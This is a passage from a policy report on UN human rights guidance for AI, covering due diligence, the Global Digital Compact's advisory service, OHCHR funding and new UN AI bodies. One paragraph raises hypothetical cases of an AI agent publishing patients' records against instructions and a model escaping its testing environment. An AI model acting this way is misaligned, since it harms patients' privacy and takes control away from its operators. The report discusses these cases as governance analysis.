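Grouping harms by right also does not resolve conflicts between rights. A filter that blocked every fake image of a politician would stop some sexual abuse, but it would also suppress satire. A state that required such a filter would have to apply the usual tests of necessity and proportionality. A company could apply the same tests, but it would be judging its own filter. At the same June session, Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in India asked how an assessor could put some rights ahead of others when rights depend on one another.

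The taxonomy does not rank risks either. The severity test in the UN's draft guidance would help, since it would rank a sexual deepfake of a child well above a chatbot's mistake about who wrote a novel. But the guidance has no formula for weighing the gravity of a harm against the number of people affected, so it would be harder to compare a single deepfake with a false rumour that reaches ten million people but may hurt each of them much less.

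None of the ten headings deals specifically with AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, though due diligence can still apply to such systems. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, publishes patients' records against instructions, the patients lose their privacy and the company running the agent should answer for it. But a model that escapes a testing environment without doing damage has not yet harmed anyone's rights. A company that looked only for harms to the ten rights could overlook the escape as a warning sign, although due diligence is supposed to cover potential as well as actual harm. B-Tech could address this by listing loss of control as a source of risk under several of the rights.

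### Use by companies and UN bodies

Some companies routinely carry out due diligence. In July 2025 Fiona Cura-Pietre, Nokia's head of human rights, described it as a mandatory step before every sale, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Transformation for all* (2025). Nokia sells communications networks and is mainly concerned that customers will use them to violate privacy or suppress expression. It checks before the sale because it has little control afterwards, and its managers must be willing to turn down a deal. Outside assessors also review its practices through the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, investors, academics and civil society groups. Nokia's approach is closer to what Fatafta wanted than the UN's own guidance is.

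At the June session, Alexandria Walden said that Google's board reviews human rights risks and that its staff test its AI systems by trying to make them fail. At DNA, part of the telecommunications company Telenor, Elina Thorström leads a group that examines individual AI applications for risks to rights, security and privacy. But Walden, Thorström and Cura-Pietre described their methods without crediting B-Tech's taxonomy or giving an example of a generative AI product that their companies had changed or withdrawn after a human rights assessment.

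The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) describes a software company that uses due diligence in decisions throughout a product's life, and says this approach has reduced misuse. The guide does not name the company, so the claim is hard to check.

Kakkar suggested that companies may be more willing to look for problems when finding one carries no penalty, and said it is unclear how serious a risk must be before a company has to act. Voluntary checks are also easy to skip. The Working Group on Business and Human Rights told the UN Human Rights Council in 2025 that there were "significant gaps" in laws on how states and businesses buy and deploy AI. CADE's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* summarises a guide that recommends combining legal duties with voluntary measures, and matching them to a company's part in the harm. A written standard can be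 useful in court even if it carries no penalty. Gbenga Sesan of the Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights organisation, said at the July session that campaigners use the business and human rights framework in litigation to show where a company fell short.

Among UN bodies, UNHCR has the best-documented experience. In January 2023 it tested the third draft on case studies from the field, with free advice from the law firm DLA Piper. One case study concerned the use of social media to warn people on the move about exploitation and trafficking. A regional bureau then carried out a full risk assessment and made what Oakeshott called "quite important adjustments". This is the clearest sign that the guidance has changed anything, though the account comes from UNHCR itself. UNHCR now lists the guidance on its website, but that does not show whether it has reassessed its biometric registration.

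Guidance for UN bodies is harder to apply to the World Bank because it mostly lends to governments, which run the projects themselves. David Satola, a lawyer at the bank, said in Kyoto that the guidance would not translate directly into rules for borrowers. During the pandemic, the bank had instead written data protection terms into its loan agreements with countries that had no data protection laws. Those agreements are treaties, so their terms bind the borrower, which the guidance cannot do.

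Chou-Lambert recalled that the UN Secretariat had also considered a contact-tracing system during the pandemic and rejected it because the proposed partner could not meet its privacy requirements. The guidance is meant to encourage decisions like this, but the Secretariat made this one before the guidance was finished.

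## Human rights advice in the Global Digital Compact and UN bodies on AI

By 2023 UN human rights bodies had written so much about digital technology that the Human Rights Council asked OHCHR to map it. Campbell presented the resulting report, A/HRC/56/45, to the Council on 1 and 2 July 2024. It covers Council resolutions, OHCHR's studies, and the work of the committees that monitor treaties and of the Council's independent experts, who had discussed digitalisation in at least 135 reports. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints the report for a model UN conference.

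OHCHR concluded that human rights law already contains the rules needed for digital technology. It blamed shortfalls in protection on "gaps in implementation rather than a lack of established obligations". Campbell made the same point to the Council on OHCHR's behalf, according to the Geneva Centre.

### Gaps, recommendations and responses

Campbell described three gaps to the Council. Too many UN bodies work on technology without coordinating, and their conclusions can conflict. Their documents are scattered across databases with poor search functions. States and companies have no clear way to request detailed advice on a particular problem, such as a draft law or a large digital infrastructure project.

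The lack of specific advice probably matters most. In the universal periodic review, for example, states examine one another's human rights records and make very short recommendations. OHCHR cites one that simply urges a government to regulate social media. A government could comply by passing a law that jails its critics. An adviser who read the bill could point out that its definition of "false information" was too vague and suggest better wording before parliament voted.

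The other two gaps explain less. The poor visibility of OHCHR's documents, which the office calls "a major obstacle" to putting recommendations into practice, is not why governments hack journalists' phones.

The report's main recommendation was an advisory service within OHCHR. It would help governments write laws and policies, and give technology companies its views on their responsibilities and on remedies for victims. OHCHR also wanted a better-funded online library and more technical experts. It suggested that the Council's independent experts form a coordination group, and that the Council bring human rights into talks on trade, intellectual property and cybercrime.

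Fifty-three delegations spoke in the debate. South Korea, on behalf of 52 countries, called for stronger safeguards when states use new technologies. The European Union fully supported OHCHR's work. Qatar, speaking for the Gulf states, agreed that advice to governments needed funding. China, speaking for a group, focused on women's participation and on helping developing countries catch up in AI. Costa Rica asked for a moratorium on all spyware until safeguards exist.

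The Geneva Centre's summary mentions no delegation that disputed OHCHR's central claim. That is weak evidence that they agreed, because a government can endorse existing law in general while rejecting OHCHR's reading of it. Notes from Luxembourg's Permanent Mission in Geneva (2024) list the report among the starting documents for diplomats considering what more the Council should do about AI.

### Does existing law suffice?

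Human rights treaties use general terms, which lets courts apply them to technologies their drafters did not foresee. In *Podchasov v. Russia*, decided in February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights applied a treaty from 1950 and found that Russia had violated the right to privacy by requiring the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt users' messages. OHCHR cites the judgment as an example of courts drawing on UN human rights reports.

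There is also a tactical argument for keeping the existing rules. OHCHR's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) warned that reopening settled questions could lead to "retrogression, rather than progress". Governments that want more control over the internet would help write any new treaty, and might use the negotiations to weaken rights they have already accepted.

But *Podchasov* also shows the limits of OHCHR's diagnosis. Russia had left the European human rights convention by the time of the judgment, so the ruling had little chance of changing Russian practice. The obligation existed and a court had explained it clearly, but there was no way to make the government comply. Neither advice nor a better database can provide one.

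The claim is weaker still for companies. OHCHR's full sentence refers to obligations for states and "responsibilities for businesses", and those responsibilities come mainly from the UN Guiding Principles, which are not binding. Yuval Shany examines attempts to extend human rights law to the largest technology companies, which the law does not already bind as it binds states.

OHCHR says that states have a duty to regulate companies. That works when the company and its victims are in the same country and the government is willing to act. But if an American company's AI system harms people in Kenya, Kenya has a duty to protect them and little power over the company. The United States could regulate the company, but it is unclear whether it has a duty to, because governments disagree about how far a state's human rights duties extend to people abroad.

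OHCHR wants new national laws, including bans on some AI and mandatory due diligence. It can reconcile this with its claim by treating national laws as a way to implement international ones. But if every law a parliament might pass counts as implementation, almost no failure could be evidence against the claim.

States have sometimes wanted new international rules. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024, which the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) calls the first binding one in the world. The mapping report mentions a Human Rights Council working group on an international framework for private military and security companies, including their activities in cyberspace. OHCHR's claim is most convincing when a government shuts down the internet or spies on its critics, because the duties are clear and the government is ignoring them,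 and least convincing when a company in one country harms people in another.

### The advisory service, draft by draft

While the Council discussed the mapping report in Geneva, governments in New York were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. In its April 2023 submission to that process, OHCHR mainly asked that human rights be an "overarching framework" for the compact rather than one topic among several. It also repeated its 2021 call for bans and moratoriums on some AI. It did not ask for an advisory service. The Secretary-General suggested the service the following month, in a policy brief on the compact.

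The paragraph on the service changed in every available version. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) came out on 1 April, followed by *GDC rev.1* on 15 May, a second revision on 26 June and *GDC Rev 3* (2024) on 11 July. The United Nations' *Objective 3.2*, a page that tracks the compact's implementation, gives the wording states adopted that September.

| Version | What states would do | Conditions |
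|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | "request the Secretary-General to submit a proposal" for a service | On request; the General Assembly would consider the proposal |
| First revision | "support the Secretary-General's call" for a service within OHCHR | On request; "through voluntary resources" |
| Second revision | "take note of OHCHR's ongoing efforts", including setting up a service | On request; "within existing resources" |
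| Third revision | "acknowledge OHCHR's ongoing efforts" through a service | On request; "within existing and voluntary resources" |
| Adopted text | "acknowledge" those efforts | On request; "within existing mandate and with voluntary resources" |

The zero draft offered the most because it would have put a proposal before the General Assembly, which controls the UN's regular budget. This made funding from that budget possible, though not guaranteed. The first revision was firmer in that states would have supported the service outright, but it removed the Assembly's decision and left the funding to donors.

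The second revision had the weakest language on the service. Its phrase "take note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval in UN documents, and "within existing resources" meant that OHCHR would have had to take staff and money from other work. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) described the language on the service as "lighter" than before. Campbell recommended the service to the Council less than a week after this draft appeared.

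The later texts restored some of what OHCHR had lost. "Acknowledge" is slightly more favourable than "take note of", and OHCHR could again raise money for the service. The words "within existing mandate" probably change little, though they sound restrictive, because the General Assembly resolution that created the High Commissioner's post in 1993 already provides for advisory services when a state asks for them. The office still lost the prospect of a new mandate and secure funding.

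OHCHR got part of what it wanted in the rest of the compact. The third revision based the whole agreement on international law, including human rights law, and committed states to refrain from internet shutdowns. But it put most of its specific human rights promises under one heading, which OHCHR had hoped to avoid. The adopted compact contains no moratorium on AI.

### Objections to the final wording

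Civil society groups protested during the negotiations. In a joint letter published by ECNL (2024), a European organisation that works on non-profit law, they regretted that states had weakened the paragraph on the service. They argued that governments in the "Global Majority", meaning most of the world outside the rich Western countries, needed the help most, and that without it OHCHR's work on technology might "gather dust on the shelf".

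The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, made a similar complaint in 2026, saying negotiators had reduced the service to being available merely "upon request". The zero draft already included that condition, though negotiators did narrow the service in other ways. The condition is still a weakness, because a government that wants to use a surveillance law against its opponents can simply not ask for advice.

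No government seems to have explained publicly why it wanted a weaker paragraph. Saving money is one plausible reason, given how often the wording on resources changed between drafts. Concern about sovereignty is another. According to *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China*, from the American think tank CEPA, Russia and China promoted the idea that states should fully control their own digital systems, and Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the finished compact. But the article describes the dispute over the whole agreement and does not show that any of these countries objected to the advisory service.

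Several states also objected to a draft under a silence procedure, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. In such a procedure, a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline. The third revision went through this procedure, but the states could have been objecting to any of its many other paragraphs.

### Funding and use by 2026

OHCHR has started the service on a small scale. The UN's tracking page lists one completed milestone, an event with the United Kingdom and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom. The next milestone, still in progress, involved preparing fundraising materials and expanding pilot projects on "a narrow range" of topics in 2025, with broader growth planned for 2026 if funding allowed. The page does not show how many governments or companies have asked for advice, what they asked about or whether they followed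 it.

A shortage of money was a serious obstacle. In 2025 OHCHR received $191.5 million of its approved regular budget of $246 million, according to fundsforNGOs (2026). It also sought $500 million in voluntary contributions and received $257.8 million. The advisory service depends on voluntary contributions, and has to compete for them with investigations of killings and torture.

The outlook for 2026 was little better. In December 2025, forty states warned against a proposed 15% cut to the office's budget, according to Democracy Without Borders' *UN's human rights work under massive pressure, forty states warn*. The General Assembly approved $224.3 million, about 9% less than the year before, and OHCHR lowered its voluntary appeal to $400 million. Türk asked donors for more money without conditions attached. Such money would suit an advisory service, because a government that needed help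 with facial recognition might have to wait if, for example, a donor paid only for advice on online hate speech.

### The World Summit review

OHCHR's *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (2024), submitted in Campbell's name that December, comes from a separate UN process, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. At the summit, held in 2003 and 2005, governments agreed on "action lines", areas of work ranging from internet access to the ethics of technology. For the review, the UN asked its agencies to report on their part in the results.

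Campbell's submission calls for strengthening four things: awareness of human rights law, its application to digital development, its accurate interpretation, and funding for the UN bodies that help states with it. This fits the mapping report's claim closely, since none of the four is a missing rule. But the submission also says that "International Data Governance is needed" to protect individuals while opening up more data for the public good, which sounds more like a call for something new.

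The submission is more direct about corporate and government power than the mapping report's main conclusions. It warns that corporate consolidation is making inequality worse, that business models are "more intrusive than ever", and that technology companies running public services are "more and more becoming the operating system of government itself". It also warns that governments have gained new means of surveillance, including commercial spyware, and that broad laws against disinformation can themselves endanger rights.

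A welfare ministry might use one company's AI to check claims, store records and answer the public. If the system starts rejecting valid claims, the state is still responsible under human rights law. But the ministry may be unable to inspect the software, or to replace it without stopping payments, and the government may hesitate to fine a company it depends on. This dependence would make the state less able to carry out its legal duty. That problem is harder to solve than a government's ignorance of the law, and advice alone would not be enough.

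The form does not develop the point, and parts of it look unfinished. One sentence in the list of new challenges is only "The governance of AI".

The compact had invited OHCHR to support its implementation alongside four agencies that coordinate the summit's follow-up. The submission in Campbell's name suggested that the review "could consider strengthening" human rights across all the action lines to reflect that role.

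Contributions to the review differed in how much they emphasized human rights. Switzerland wanted to keep the zero draft's "strong and explicit" human rights language and its references to OHCHR. UN DESA, the UN's department for economic and social affairs, published proposed wording that would have reaffirmed each state's sovereign right to set national rules for the internet "in conformity with international law". The reference to international law leaves room for human rights, but the wording emphasizes the state's freedom to decide. When the General Assembly finished the review in December 2025, it reaffirmed that people have the same rights online as offline and made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN body.

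### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The compact also led to two UN bodies devoted to AI, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, a temporary group of experts, had recommended both in its final report of September 2024. The group also said that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law.

Earlier drafts of the compact gave both bodies more to do. In the first revision, the panel would have helped to develop common definitions of AI, methods for assessing it and measures for reducing its risks. A contact group of government experts would have met every year to promote safety practices that "comply with international human rights law". The second revision removed those tasks from the panel and replaced the contact group with a Global Dialogue with a lighter role, as Digital Watch noted. But it also added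 a commitment to transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI.

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 and scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's 40 members summarise research on AI's risks and benefits but do not prescribe policy. The Dialogue lets governments and others discuss AI governance, with human rights as one of several themes. Neither body can rule that a state has violated someone's rights or order a remedy. OHCHR can still influence them by supplying evidence and legal analysis, such as its June 2026 report on AI. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes that report as clarifying states' obligations. Campbell has no documented role in the advisory body, the panel or the Dialogue.

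Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, a limit that the compact's third revision had also set. The UN's new forum on AI will therefore not cover governments' use of AI to choose targets. Yet Campbell told the Council in 2024 that military technology deserved more attention from the human rights system. The Council had already asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study the subject.
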